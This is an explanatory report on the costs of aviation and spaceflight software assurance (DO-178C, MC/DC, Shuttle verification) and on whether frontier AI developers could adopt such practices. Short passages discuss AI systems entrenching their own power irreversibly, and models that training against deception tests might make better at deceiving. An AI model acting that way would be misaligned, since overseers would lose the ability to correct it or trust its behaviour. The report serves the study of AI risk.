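# The cost of aerospace-grade assurance and whether AI developers could bear it

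## What is aerospace-grade assurance, and who wants AI built to it?

Aerospace-grade assurance is the work aircraft and spacecraft makers do to produce evidence, before anyone flies, that a vehicle is safe enough to use. It is distinct from designing and building the vehicle. Civil aviation has written standards for it, and government authorities check that manufacturers follow them. Since at least 2021, some people in AI have argued that frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, should work with the same care. The cost to developers would depend on which parts of the practice they adopted, because some parts cost much more than others.

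### The basic terms

Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, describes certification as the scrutiny of an argument. A manufacturer claims that a system is safe, offers evidence, and explains why the evidence supports the claim. The evidence includes facts about the product, such as test results, and about how people made it, such as the coding rules they followed.

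Rushby's example is a fire in the cargo hold of an airliner. Engineers can guard against it with an automatic system that detects and puts out fires, but they must then ask how that system might fail and what new dangers it introduces. They use the answers to write requirements. *Verification* is checking, by review, analysis and test, that the finished system meets those requirements. *Validation* is checking that the requirements were the right ones, and most problems arise there. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) class the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes as validation failures, because nobody had dealt properly with the hazard of a single faulty sensor.

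In *independent verification and validation*, an organisation separate from the developer does the checking, ideally with its own management, methods and budget. *Certification* is the authority's final, formal approval. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but never software alone, because many hazards come from systems interacting in unexpected ways.

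Spacecraft makers often cannot test their product where it will operate. Byrnes (2026), in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, gives the example of a sensor for the Parker Solar Probe, a NASA spacecraft that flies through the corona, the sun's outer atmosphere. Engineers could expose the sensor to radiation and heat on the ground, but it would first encounter the corona during the mission itself. *Qualification* is formal testing to show that a design works in every environment it will meet. For a space project, the tests may include vibration, vacuum, spinning in a centrifuge and extreme temperatures. *Configuration control* means that nobody changes an approved design without formal review, because a change may invalidate the evidence from those tests.

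A craft that carries people also needs a *human rating*, NASA's certification that the spacecraft and its rocket are fit for a crew. Even with this rating, spaceflight remains dangerous by everyday standards. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), a personal essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives NASA's threshold as a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a single mission. It puts the actual failure rate of crewed launches closer to 1 in 100.

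### How DO-178C grades software

Civil aviation authorities judge airborne software by a standard called DO-178C. The series began in 1982, and a joint American and European committee finished the current version in 2011. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) describes it as an update of DO-178B, from 1992, and not a substantial revision. A manufacturer may propose another way to satisfy the authorities. Under the European regulator's guidance, EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, a manufacturer that chooses DO-178C should meet every objective for its software's level. An objective is a result to show, for example, that each requirement traces to code and tests. The developer mostly decides how to achieve it.

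The level follows from the harm that a failure could do. Engineers assess the aircraft first, asking what would happen if a function stopped or (often worse) misbehaved, and the software inherits its level from the answer. Umer (2025), in *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development*, names the flight control computer as a typical Level A case, since its failure could cost the aircraft and the lives aboard. Ribeiro, Silva and Aguiar (2023), in *Beyond Tradition*, give these counts:

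| Level | Worst effect of a software failure | Objectives | Of which verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: multiple deaths and loss of the aircraft | 71 | 43 |
| B | Hazardous: large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | 69 | 41 |
| C | Major: significant loss of safety margin, discomfort, possible injuries | 62 | 34 |
| D | Minor: slight loss of safety margin or slightly more work for the crew | 26 | 9 |
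| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

Level A has only two more objectives than Level B, but it requires more independent checking. Someone other than the author of the work must do the checking for 30 objectives at Level A, compared with 18 at Level B.

Level A also requires *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC), which means testers must show that each condition in a decision independently affects the outcome. Suppose the cargo-hold system releases its gas only if a sensor detects smoke and the crew have armed the system. Testers need one case with both conditions true, one in which only the smoke is missing, and one in which only the arming is missing. They do the same for every other decision in the program, many with more conditions. They must also derive the tests from the requirements while measuring coverage on the code. Rushby explains that this exposes code that no requirement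 accounts for and forces people to write very detailed requirements.

Rushby counts 66, 65, 57 and 28 objectives at Levels A to D of the older DO-178B. Cost figures from before 2012 therefore refer to a slightly different list of objectives.

### The proposals

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued on Twitter in 2021 for adopting "safety best practices that are common in other professional engineering fields", and said that people worried about extinction were making a serious mistake by rejecting them. A year later, Achiam asked for "hundreds of pages of documentation" specifying AI behaviour, with acceptable error tolerances for each area of use. Byrnes quotes both statements to disagree with them.

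Other proposals refer explicitly to the aviation standard. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) recommends that standards organisations set up "independent audit mechanisms following aviation DO-178C model", with a certificate that carries legal weight. It also recommends that developers produce a safety case with each major model release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and there is a growing literature on applying them to frontier AI.

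*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes that the public deliberate on acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI, much as experts in aviation settled on one in a billion. Almost all current AI standards govern how a developer works. The paper proposes that standards specify what a system "must demonstrably be able to do before it is deployed".

One of the overlapping reasons for these requests is that nobody has settled how much evidence is enough. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that aircraft developers can look up the rigour a given risk demands, whereas frontier AI has no such standard and each company decides for itself. Another reason is the size of the stakes. The engineer writing for MIRI estimates that operators of a well-run refinery accept, from any single source, roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death. AI experts surveyed in 2023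 gave a median estimate of 5 to 10 per cent for the chance of human extinction from AI. The engineer acknowledges that the comparison is loose, because the survey figure covers a whole field rather than one project in one year and leaves out the benefits. Even so, the engineer thinks a mature industry would not begin an operation whose safety it could not guarantee to the required confidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby, who have spent their careers on critical systems, make the most detailed comparison. They break the traditional process into eight steps:

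1. Describe the environment in which the system will work.
2. State what the system is to do.
3. Analyse the hazards.
4. Write safety requirements, including acceptable failure rates.
5. Validate those requirements against the hazards.
6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Build it, and verify that it meets the safety requirements.
8. Assemble the whole into an assurance case, the general form of a safety case.

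They found that the corporate and national AI safety frameworks they examined contain only weak forms of assurance, such as red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. They make an exception for "Guaranteed Safe AI", a research proposal for "high-assurance quantitative guarantees" about a system's behaviour, but judge that it covers only steps 1, 4 and 7. They also hold that a developer cannot get from everyday to critical reliability by putting more effort into the same methods. If they are right, multiplying an AI company's current testing budget gives a poor estimate of the cost of critical assurance.

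Aviation engineers are also working on machine learning. The FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), which GE Aerospace and other organisations worked on, concerns a learned component at Level A. That component has a narrow job, though, and a general-purpose model has no comparable limit on its use.

### Failures that allow no second attempt

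Rushby attributes aviation's safety record partly to the scrupulous investigation of every accident and incident, which informs later standards. New generations of aircraft also arrive ten or twenty years apart, which leaves time to learn. Some writers on AI expect a kind of failure that nobody would get the chance to learn from.

Byrnes argues that future AI systems will at some point be spreading around the world, inventing new technologies, and in a position to entrench their own power irreversibly. Developers can test the systems in safe conditions, but no safe test reproduces that situation, so the systems must behave well the first time, with "no do-overs". Byrnes also argues that approaching the danger in small steps doesn't help. Someone who fears that a nuclear weapon of a certain yield might ignite the atmosphere gains little by first exploding one a tenth as large, and then one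 twice that size. Byrnes calls the practices of high-reliability engineering "the bare minimum" for this kind of problem.

Byrnes nonetheless rejects Achiam's specification. Byrnes argues that designers can write down what a bridge or a sensor has to do, whereas an AI able to found and run an innovative company would be valuable because nobody could say in advance what it should do each day. On this view, the practices are indispensable, but nobody yet knows how to apply them to such an AI.

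One reader of the essay objected that AI companies already write long specifications for their current models and lengthen them as the models improve. Another thought engineers should set a lower target, such as a 99.99 per cent success rate for a single model response against certain attacks. Byrnes replied that a car can be that reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still fail in cold rain, and that no developer had yet built a language model that resists every prompt designed to bypass its safeguards.

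The MIRI essay also gives a reason to distrust the tests themselves. Training a model to pass tests for deception may make it better at deceiving. This would turn evident failures, like a flat tyre, into hidden ones, like a flat spare that the driver doesn't discover until it is needed.

The argument assumes that an AI failure could be irreversible, and people in the field disagree about how likely that is. If the assumption is right, the aerospace record is somewhat encouraging, because Byrnes saw careful teams build novel devices that worked perfectly on the first full-scale attempt. But those teams had detailed models of how their devices worked and could compare every test with a prediction. AI developers do not have that kind of understanding of their systems.

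### Process adoption and reliability demonstration

The proposals ask for two different things. *Process adoption* means using aerospace methods, such as independent checking, configuration control and failure investigation. *Reliability demonstration* means showing with evidence that a system fails less often than a stated rate. Even in aviation, one can be done without the other.

Under FAA guidance a catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable", which engineers read as a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. Rushby derives this figure from a fleet of 100 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, for a total of about 10⁷ hours. Each aircraft has 10 systems with 10 potentially catastrophic failure conditions apiece, or 100 in all. If none of them is to occur in the life of the fleet, each must be rarer than about once in 10⁷ × 100 = 10⁹ hours.

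Yet a developer that meets all 71 objectives has not measured any failure rate. The objectives concern correctness, and Level A simply demands more evidence of it. Rushby connects the two with a simple bound, here for a system that acts on demand:

P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure, if imperfect)

Nuclear regulators set the first factor to 1, assuming that the software has flaws, and rely on extensive random testing to show that the second is below about 1 in 1,000. Aircraft certification instead sets the second factor to 1, so assurance depends entirely on how well the development process keeps flaws out. Rushby doubts that the process achieves one in a billion. Several software-related incidents had occurred in far fewer than a billion hours of operation, which suggested a rate for recent software of perhaps one in ten million per hour, or worse.

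An AI developer could likewise apply aerospace discipline to its ordinary software and its organisation and still not know how often its model misbehaves. Bloomfield and Rushby write that engineers can only test learned components from the outside, by methods that "deliver very low confidence". They suggest surrounding the model with simpler, well-assured guards that check its behaviour as it runs. The audits in *Catastrophic Liability* mostly concern process, and industry has decades of experience from which to estimate their cost. Demonstrating the failure rates in *Bounding the Black Box* could cost far more and may need evidence that nobody yet knows how to collect.

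### What to count

Besides money, aerospace-grade assurance takes time and skilled staff. Time matters because a company that releases a product later loses income and market position. Skilled staff are scarce, and much of the FAA's oversight falls to "designated engineering representatives", experienced people whom the agency approves but the manufacturers employ.

Finally, aerospace-grade assurance makes a design harder to change. Umer notes that under aerospace's traditional method of working in sequential phases, changing a requirement during implementation is difficult and expensive. Umer also reports a Level A project that worked in short cycles but had to repeat verification activities from cycle to cycle. A commenter on Byrnes's essay, who has long experience of large cloud systems, describes the same problem outside aerospace. Beyond about 99.9 per cent reliability, the commenter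 says, each further step costs far more than the last and means fewer features, slower changes and closer monitoring in operation.

The cost of assurance is the difference between the cost of the assured product and the cost of the same product built with ordinary care. A programme's total cost is too high a figure, because most of an airliner's or a capsule's budget would go on design, materials and manufacture however lightly anyone checked the result. Company accounts seldom show the difference, and assurance costs are hard to separate from the rest because engineers develop the design and the safety argument together.

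Old sums are also misleading unless they are in constant dollars, meaning the prices of one stated year. By US consumer prices, a dollar in 1966 bought roughly what ten dollars bought in 2025. This report uses 2025 prices throughout, except for AI developers' 2026 spending, which is given as reported because one year's inflation is small compared with the other uncertainties.

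## What does it cost to verify the most critical flight software?

Almost all of the cost of assuring software is labour. Published figures are scarce. Dupuy and Leveson (2000) observed in *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion* that companies are understandably unwilling to release details of how they test. One aircraft project at Level A, the strictest DO-178C level, reported about 1.6 hours of work for each line of source code, or roughly $160 to $240 a line at plausible hourly rates. NASA's figures for the Space Shuttle are much larger and harder to express per line, but they come with a long record of the software's errors.

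### A fly-by-wire project in Brazil

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces, so a software failure can bring the aircraft down. A Brazilian company identified only by the pseudonym Harpia developed such software between June 2013 and December 2017. It had about 200 software engineers and had completed one similar project. A US supplier wrote the low-level software that handles the hardware and the flow of data. Harpia wrote the control laws, which turn the pilot's commands into movements of the control surfaces, and the functions for managing failures and testing the system.

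| | Estimated | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Source lines | 140,000 | 170,000 |
| Person-months of work | 1,257 | 1,780 |
| Calendar months | 30.6 | 54 |
| Average staff | 41 | 33 |
| Peak staff | 50 | 55 |

The project met all 71 Level A objectives. From planning to certification it took 270,560 hours:

270,560 hours ÷ 170,000 lines ≈ 1.6 hours per line

The engineers therefore averaged about five lines per eight-hour day. At $100 an hour for pay and overheads, each line would have cost $159 and the whole program $27 million. At $150 an hour, a line would have cost $239 and the program $41 million. Both rates are illustrative, in 2025 prices, and Harpia's own were probably lower. The hours cover all the engineers' work, including writing requirements, reviewing each other's work and testing, and only a small part was typing code.

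It is unclear from the project's published account whether the hours include the supplier's work. The 170,000 lines seem to include it, because Harpia's planners made their estimate for both companies' software together. The account gives the peak staff as 48 engineers in one place and 55 in another. The supplier's staff might explain the difference, but that is a guess. If the supplier wrote a quarter of the lines and its hours are missing, Harpia's own work took 2.1 hours per line, so the figure of 1.6 is more likely to be too low than too high. On the other hand, a tool generated some of the code, and generated lines take less time to write than handwritten ones.

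Harpia's staffing also differed from the usual pattern. A typical software project puts about half of its effort into coding and less than a third into integration and testing. Harpia's team grew from 12 people on requirements to 40 on design, 45 on coding, 50 on integration and 55 on verification. This emphasis on verification fits the standard, in which 43 of the 71 objectives (61 per cent) concern verification. That percentage does not measure verification's share of the cost, though, and the company released no breakdown of hours by activity.

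### Why the estimate was wrong

Harpia's planners used COCOMO II, a formula that software engineers fitted to past projects:

person-months = 2.94 × (thousands of lines)^1.1107 × 1.767

The exponent depends on factors such as how well the team works together and how rigid the process is. Because it is greater than 1, a program twice as long takes about 2.16 times the work. The formula's last factor is the product of sixteen multipliers, including 1.26 for very high reliability, 1.23 for heavy documentation and 0.78 for good tools. For 140,000 lines of code, the formula gives 1,257 person-months.

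The published account mistakenly puts the estimating error at 40 per cent. Its formula divides the shortfall by the actual effort, which gives (1,780 − 1,257) ÷ 1,780, or 29 per cent. The mistake may have come from dividing by the estimate instead, which gives 42 per cent.

More than half of the shortfall came from underestimating the program's length. With the true 170,000 lines, the same formula gives about 1,560 person-months, 12 per cent below the actual figure. The account attributes the shortfall to Level A work for which COCOMO II has no setting, such as structural coverage and reviews by someone other than the author. That is plausible, but only about 220 person-months remain to be explained, and missing or double-counted supplier hours could account for that many.

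The schedule estimate was much less accurate. COCOMO II gave a schedule of 36 months, and Harpia planned for 85 per cent of that because the aircraft had to reach the market by a set date. The work took 54 months, 50 per cent longer than the COCOMO II estimate. The team was smaller on average than planned, which partly explains the delay, and several members were new to this kind of system. A company that wants Level A software quickly needs a large team with the right experience from the start, and Harpia was still assembling its team when the project began.

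### How much of the cost is assurance?

The $159 to $239 is the total cost of a finished, certified line of code, and assurance accounts for only part of it. Nobody also built Harpia's software to ordinary standards for comparison, so estimates of the extra cost of assurance have to come from other sources.

The avionics maker Rockwell Collins prepared one set of figures, based on industry experience, for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. The figures show how many lines of code an engineer completes per day at each level of the older DO-178B standard. The costs below assume an eight-hour day at $100 an hour.

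| Level | Lines per person per day | Cost per line |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 to 12 | $67 to $267 |
| B | 8 to 20 | $40 to $100 |
| C | 15 to 40 | $20 to $53 |
| D | 25 to 64 | $13 to $32 |

Harpia's five lines a day fall within the Level A range, towards the expensive end. A Level A line costs five to eight times as much as a Level D line, depending on which ends of the ranges you compare. Eurocontrol's document also includes models that estimate lower costs. The ranges are wide enough that an efficient Level A team could work faster than a slow Level B team.

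Consultants who help companies through certification estimate much lower premiums. AFuzion's *DO-178C Costs Versus Benefits* compares each level with what it calls medium-quality development, such as good financial or consumer software. Solcept, an engineering firm that has compared several estimates, lists the increases given by the consultant Vance Hilderman in a work of nearly the same title. Moving from Level E, which has no objectives, to Level D adds 5 per cent to the cost, moving from D to C adds 35 per cent, and moving from C to B adds 10 per cent. Together, these increases make Level B software about 1.6 times as expensive as Level E software. By comparison, the midpoints of the Eurocontrol ranges imply that moving from D to B alone roughly triples the cost. Solcept considers the increases between levels in the Rockwell Collins figures probably too high.

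AFuzion sells certification help and has a reason to make certification look affordable, while an equipment maker advising a public body may have a reason to make it look expensive. But much of the disagreement disappears when the estimates assume the same starting point. Solcept also lists Hilderman's figures for a company that begins with only basic development. Adding proper requirements, design and tests, and then the practices of uncertified safety work, multiplies the effort by 3.15. Reaching Level D multiplies it by a further 1.4, and going from there to Level B by a further 1.3. The total is a factor of 5.7, excluding tools. The modest premium applies to companies that already write requirements, review designs and test against them, because it leaves out the cost of adopting those practices.

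The COCOMO II multipliers for reliability and documentation, 1.26 and 1.23, give a third estimate. Together they raise the cost by 55 per cent over a project with average demands, so assurance accounts for $56 to $85 of the cost of each Harpia line. If Level A instead costs nearly seven times as much as Level D, as the middle of the Eurocontrol ranges implies, assurance accounts for $135 to $203. The estimate depends more on the starting point than on the hourly rate, so anyone who quotes a single premium for Level A should say what practices the company followed before.

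### Testing each condition

Much of the complaint about Level A concerns MC/DC, the requirement to show that each condition has its own effect. Suppose the cargo-hold fire system releases its gas when the crew have armed it and a sensor detects either smoke or heat. The three conditions have eight possible combinations. Four tests satisfy the rule:

| Test | Armed | Smoke | Heat | Gas released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
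| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the system is armed, and they have different outcomes. The same is true of tests 1 and 3 for smoke, and of tests 3 and 4 for heat.

A weaker rule would require only that every condition, and the decision as a whole, be true in at least one test and false in at least one. Two tests would be enough, one with every condition true and one with every condition false. If the programmer typed "and" where the requirement had "or", the system would wait for both smoke and heat. The faulty program would pass both tests, but a smouldering fire that gives off smoke and little heat would keep burning. Test 1 in the table exposes the mistake.

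Hayhurst and Veerhusen explain in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* that a chain of *n* conditions joined by "and", or by "or", needs *n* + 1 tests, while trying every combination takes 2^*n*. For ten conditions, that is 11 tests rather than 1,024. The expense comes instead from finding program inputs that produce each required combination deep inside the code, and from explaining every gap that remains. A gap may mean that a test or requirement is missing, or that the code serves no purpose and should be removed.

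The number of tests also depends on how a programmer writes the decision. Hayhurst and Veerhusen give the example of "A or B, but not both". Three tests can satisfy the rule if the programming language has a single operator for this. If the programmer writes it as "(A or B) and not (A and B)", the rule requires all four combinations, even though the two versions behave identically. In a 2016 study for the FAA, *Software Assurance Approaches, Considerations, and Limitations*, Heimdahl, Leveson and colleagues warned that contractors can structure their code, by accident or on purpose, so that MC/DC becomes easy to satisfy and the tests become poor. They were unsure whether the benefits of MC/DC justify its cost, but recommended keeping it until someone develops a better method.

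### Does the rule find errors?

Dupuy and Leveson measured the effort and benefits of MC/DC testing on the software that controls the orientation of HETE-2, a small scientific satellite. The software had about 6,000 lines, and its failure could have ended the mission. The testers first checked its behaviour against the specification, as they would have done anyway. They then measured which parts of the code those tests had missed and wrote more tests to satisfy MC/DC. Measuring coverage and designing the extra tests took about 40 per cent of all testing time, even with powerful tools.

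The extra work found faults that the ordinary tests had missed. In one case, an early version of the program used a single 0 or 1 to record whether the satellite's four solar paddles were stowed or deployed. A later version recorded each paddle separately, but several places in the code still checked for a 1, so the program used the wrong figures for the satellite's balance once the paddles were out. The difference was too small to notice in simulation. In another case, the program would have crashed while handling a bad value for one of its magnetic sensors. Most of the untested code dealt with errors of this kind, which seldom occur in a normal test but matter a great deal when they do.

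It is less clear whether MC/DC itself deserves the credit. Only 11 per cent of the program's decisions had more than one condition. For the rest, MC/DC is the same as the simpler rule that tests must make each decision come out both true and false. This made MC/DC easy to satisfy, but it also means the simpler rule would have led to most of the same tests. Dupuy and Leveson found one fault that only MC/DC would have exposed, and it was harmless. They argue that the serious paddle fault was of the same type and that the simpler rule would have caught it only by luck. Their study covers one small program, and they describe it as a single data point.

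Opinions in the industry were split. *Streamlining Software Aspects of Certification* (Hayhurst, Dorsey and colleagues, 1999) reports a survey in which 300 software developers, manufacturers and FAA-approved engineers answered questions about the cost and value of the standard's requirements. Among those with Level A experience, 71 per cent had never or rarely found an error through MC/DC. Yet 21 people said they had found safety-critical errors that way. One respondent said the errors were rare but the hardest to find.

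| Requirement | Called the cost substantial | Called it somewhat or extremely valuable | Would do as much, or nearly, without the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC/DC (Level A experience only) | 67.5% | 47.5% | 24% |
| Tracing requirements to code and tests | 55% | 87% | 66% |
| Checking by a different person | 47% | 82% | 58.5% |
| Quality assurance | 32% | 57% to 79%, by objective | 73% |

A further 7 per cent called the cost of MC/DC nearly prohibitive, compared with 1 per cent for independent checking. These figures are respondents' impressions, and no company provided accounts to support them. Some answers also suggest confusion, since 13 people with Level A experience said they had never performed MC/DC. Even so, the answers can help a company decide what to adopt. Engineers would voluntarily keep most of the general practices but cut back sharply on MC/DC, which applies only at the top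 level. The practices also became cheaper with repetition. Respondents with more experience of the standard attributed less cost to independent checking, and companies with many approvals attributed less to quality assurance.

Leveson is an author of the satellite study, the survey and the FAA study, so the three are not fully independent. However, the satellite study defends MC/DC, while the FAA study casts doubt on its value.

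### The Space Shuttle's annual bill

Independence under DO-178C means only that someone other than the developer checks the work. NASA went further with the Space Shuttle and paid separate companies to check it. According to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993), NASA was spending about $100 million a year to develop and assure the Shuttle's flight software, or about $230 million in 2025 prices. The Shuttle had been flying for over a decade by then, so the money paid for changes to software that already worked.

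The main flight program, which steered the vehicle from launch to landing, had about 420,000 lines. Four computers ran identical copies and compared results every few milliseconds. A fifth held a separately written backup program in case all four failed together. The National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996) reports another 1.4 million lines that NASA maintained for use on the ground, more than three times as many as in the flight program. Engineers used this supporting code to build, test and simulate the flight program and to track its versions. It had to be as good as the flight code, since a fault in a simulator can hide a fault in the flight program.

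The yearly budget comes to about $550 per line of the main program, or about $125 per line if the supporting code is included. These are yearly costs, so they aren't comparable with Harpia's figure, which is a one-time cost for each new line. After ten years at the same rate, NASA would have spent about $5,500 per line of the main program, even though it left most of those lines unchanged in any given year. The budget also seems to have covered much more than the main program. About 275 people developed the Shuttle software at its main contractor, IBM (later Loral), and dividing the budget among them gives over $800,000 each in 2025 prices, far more than an engineer costs. Other companies wrote the backup program and the software for the main engines, and still others ran the test laboratories and prepared the data for each mission. Cost per year or per release is more informative than cost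 per line for a program that people revise for thirty years, though cost per line works for a new program with a clear beginning and end.

A 1993 National Research Council committee found that NASA issued a new version of the flight software about once a year and that each took up to 28 months to prepare, so teams had to work on several versions in parallel. After a version was delivered, NASA spent six to nine months testing it with the real flight hardware and training crews on it before its first flight.

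A shortage of test equipment, as well as people, slowed verification. Orr (2015), in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors*, recalls checking a routine for aligning the navigation instruments before the first flight. The test needed 18 hours on a computer equivalent to the one on board, but Orr had only three hours each weekend, so one run took six to seven weeks. The project did not have enough equipment to run several such tests at once until about 1991.

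### The dispute over independent checking

Of the $100 million, $3.2 million (about $7 million in 2025 prices) paid for independent verification and validation. One company, Intermetrics, examined the main and backup flight programs, and another examined the engine software. NASA had introduced this checking partly because of recommendations made after the loss of the Shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. The Shuttle Program Office planned to end it by October 1992, arguing that the extra reduction in risk did not justify the money. The office also felt that the earlier inquiries had lacked its recent documentation of the existing checks and had not properly weighed the cost of more oversight against the gain.

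NASA asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on scientific questions, whether the checking should continue. The council's committee reported in July 1992 that the software process was inadequate without it and that ending it would harm safety "both now and in the future". NASA then made the checking permanent.

The committee was not asked to estimate costs, and it based its defence on NASA's standards for vehicles that carry people, not on a calculation of lives or money saved. The dispute therefore does not settle whether the $3.2 million was worth it by the programme office's own measure, but it does show how vulnerable such spending is, even in an agency with no commercial rival. After *Challenger*, four inquiries had recommended more outside scrutiny of the software. Within about six years, the managers responsible for cost and schedule wanted to remove a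 layer of checking that took 3 per cent of the budget.

The committee also found that the checkers were less independent than the name implies. They had their own tools and staff, and the staff had taken no part in development. But their money and instructions came solely from the programme office, and a board within the programme controlled which functions they could investigate. The committee recommended moving responsibility for the checking outside the programme. That would require little extra money, but the managers would have to give up control over what the checkers looked at.

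The $3.2 million, or 3 per cent, paid for only one outside layer of the Shuttle's verification. Each contractor also had internal groups, under separate management, that reviewed requirements, tested code and controlled which modules went into a release. NASA's laboratories then tested the result again. The outside layer would have provided much less assurance without the others. An AI developer would therefore need to do more than spend 3 per cent of its budget on outside reviewers to match what NASA did.

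### What the money bought and what it missed

Before the Shuttle's first flight in April 1981, engineers recorded 2,764 errors in the main flight program but did not grade them by severity. Orr, who worked on verifying the software, applies the rate found in later flight software, about one in 50, and estimates that roughly 55 of the errors could have killed the crew. *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World* (Garman, 1981) recounts that the first launch attempt still failed about 20 minutes before scheduled lift-off, when the crew could not start the backup program alongside the main one.

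The main program still contained more than 300 errors when *Challenger* was lost, though software did not cause the loss. Orr identifies six potentially fatal errors that flew on real missions and a seventh that got as far as the launch pad. Each needed a rare combination of events. The most dramatic appeared in September 1981, when the crew of the second mission were practising an emergency landing in Spain. A third engine failed about a second after the second, and a routine restarted before it had finished its first pass. This sent the four main computers into unrelated code, and they all froze. The crew switched to the backup and recovered. The same error had been on board during the first flight.

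The error that reached the pad was in the timing of the commands that release the boosters and the fuel tank. Engineers had believed the hardware would tolerate a short delay between the "arm" and "fire" commands. A test in August 1984, hours before a launch, showed that it would not. Orr puts the chance that the program would produce that delay at one in six. NASA postponed the flight by two days and corrected the program.

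After *Challenger*, the contractors spent the pause in flights searching for errors like the ones they already knew. Five of the seven were found in that period, three of them while engineers were writing or testing software for an upgraded onboard computer. Nobody has found a potentially fatal error in the main program as flown since flights resumed in September 1988, and by 1996 no crew had needed the backup in flight. This record came from handling every fault the same way. Engineers removed it, found its cause, corrected the part of the process that let it through, and looked for others of the same type. The routine needed people who knew the program well. *Space Shuttle Program Primary Avionics Software System (PASS) Success Legacy*, a NASA retrospective, lists morale and an unstable workforce among the project's problems, especially between 1993 and 1998, when aerospace companies were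 merging.

NASA later estimated the risk of a fatal software error during ascent at 1 in 600 for the first flight, assuming that the ejection seats also failed to save the crew. By the Shuttle's last years, without ejection seats, the estimate was 1 in 4,400. Over the same period, the estimated risk of losing the vehicle and crew from any cause fell from 1 in 12 to 1 in 90, so software accounted for about 2 per cent of the risk at both dates. That is an achievement for such a complex program, but 1 in 4,400 per launch is far above the one in a billion per hour that civil aviation allows for a catastrophic failure.

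The errors that survived tended to be of kinds that inspectors rarely looked for. The 1993 committee found that the contractors' inspections compared one description of the software with a more detailed one, such as a module's requirements with its design. Inspectors rarely asked whether the requirements were right or suited the hardware, and they paid little attention to unusual situations, such as a failed part or a crew mistake. An earlier study for NASA had found that rare conditions were the leading cause of problems that appeared late in testing. Handling such conditions better during design could have prevented more than half of all failures and over two-thirds of the most severe ones.

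Two of the potentially fatal errors fit this description. In one, no requirement gave the starting value for a count of working engines, so the program would have mishandled an engine failure in the first 40 milliseconds after booster ignition. In the other, the requirements for switching between two kinds of emergency were so unclear that auditors dismissed the dangerous case as impossible.

The clearest example came in May 1992, while the programme office still planned to end the independent checking. The crew of *Endeavour*, on its maiden flight, were trying to reach a stranded Intelsat communications satellite. The routine that calculated the engine firings for the rendezvous could not reach an answer, because it stored the Shuttle's position and speed more precisely than the limits it compared them with. NASA nearly abandoned the rescue before controllers sent up a value that worked.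 The fault came from errors in the requirements, and the groups that shared responsibility for them blamed one another. The independent checkers concentrated on launch and landing, and a rendezvous routine did not count as critical.

Civil aviation has had the same experience. Heimdahl and colleagues conclude that avionics software is "relatively free from errors, albeit quite expensive". They also cite Rushby's 2013 remark that every software incident in commercial avionics up to then had come from wrong requirements for individual components, which worked as specified but did not fit together. This is partly because verification had removed most of the other causes, but it also means that more testing of code against its requirements would have done little to prevent those incidents. The finding is awkward for AI developers because Level A verification protects against departures from a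 specification, and Byrnes objected that nobody can write an adequate specification for the AI systems that cause the most concern.

Money may be better spent on the requirements themselves. Heimdahl and colleagues examined an aircraft guidance system using two methods. The traditional method starts from an accident and traces the failures that could lead to it, while the newer one looks for commands that would be unsafe even with every part working. The newer method found three times as many safety problems in the requirements, although Leveson, who developed it, co-wrote the study. Asked how to make assurance more efficient, the engineers they polled most often recommended getting the requirements right at the start, when corrections cost least.

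## What does it cost to qualify a spacecraft to carry people?

In 2014 NASA hired Boeing and SpaceX to build capsules that would take astronauts to the International Space Station. Development and test flights accounted for $2.2 billion of Boeing's contract and $1.2 billion of SpaceX's. SpaceX's capsule, Crew Dragon, received its human rating in 2020, but Boeing's Starliner still doesn't have one twelve years after NASA awarded the contracts. Those amounts cover design and construction as well as assurance, and NASA's auditors don't separate them.

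Both contracts are part of the Commercial Crew Program, which NASA used to replace the Space Shuttle after retiring it in 2011. The companies own their vehicles and sell flights to NASA. Both had to meet the same human-rating requirements for a fixed price, so the two contracts are unusually easy to compare. If meeting the requirements costs more than the fixed price, the company usually has to cover the difference, though NASA made exceptions.

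### The route to certification

NASA published its requirements in December 2011 and based them on those for earlier government vehicles. According to *NASA's Commercial Crew Program* (2016), a report by the agency's internal auditor, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), a company first submits a plan asserting that its vehicle meets the requirements at an acceptable risk. NASA certifies the vehicle once it has checked the plan and the results and is satisfied with them. The company does most of the work, but NASA stations officials at the company's sites, repeats some of the analysis and has its independent software checkers review test plans.

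Hazard reports contain much of the argument that a spacecraft is safe. Each one identifies a danger to the crew, its possible causes and the controls against it, and NASA must approve every report before certification. In 2016 Boeing expected to write 119 and SpaceX 90. A company whose design misses a requirement can ask for a *variance*, which excuses the miss permanently or temporarily. It might argue that tests show the resulting failure to be unlikely or harmless. Any NASA organisation that disagrees with the decision can appeal, if necessary to the head of the agency.

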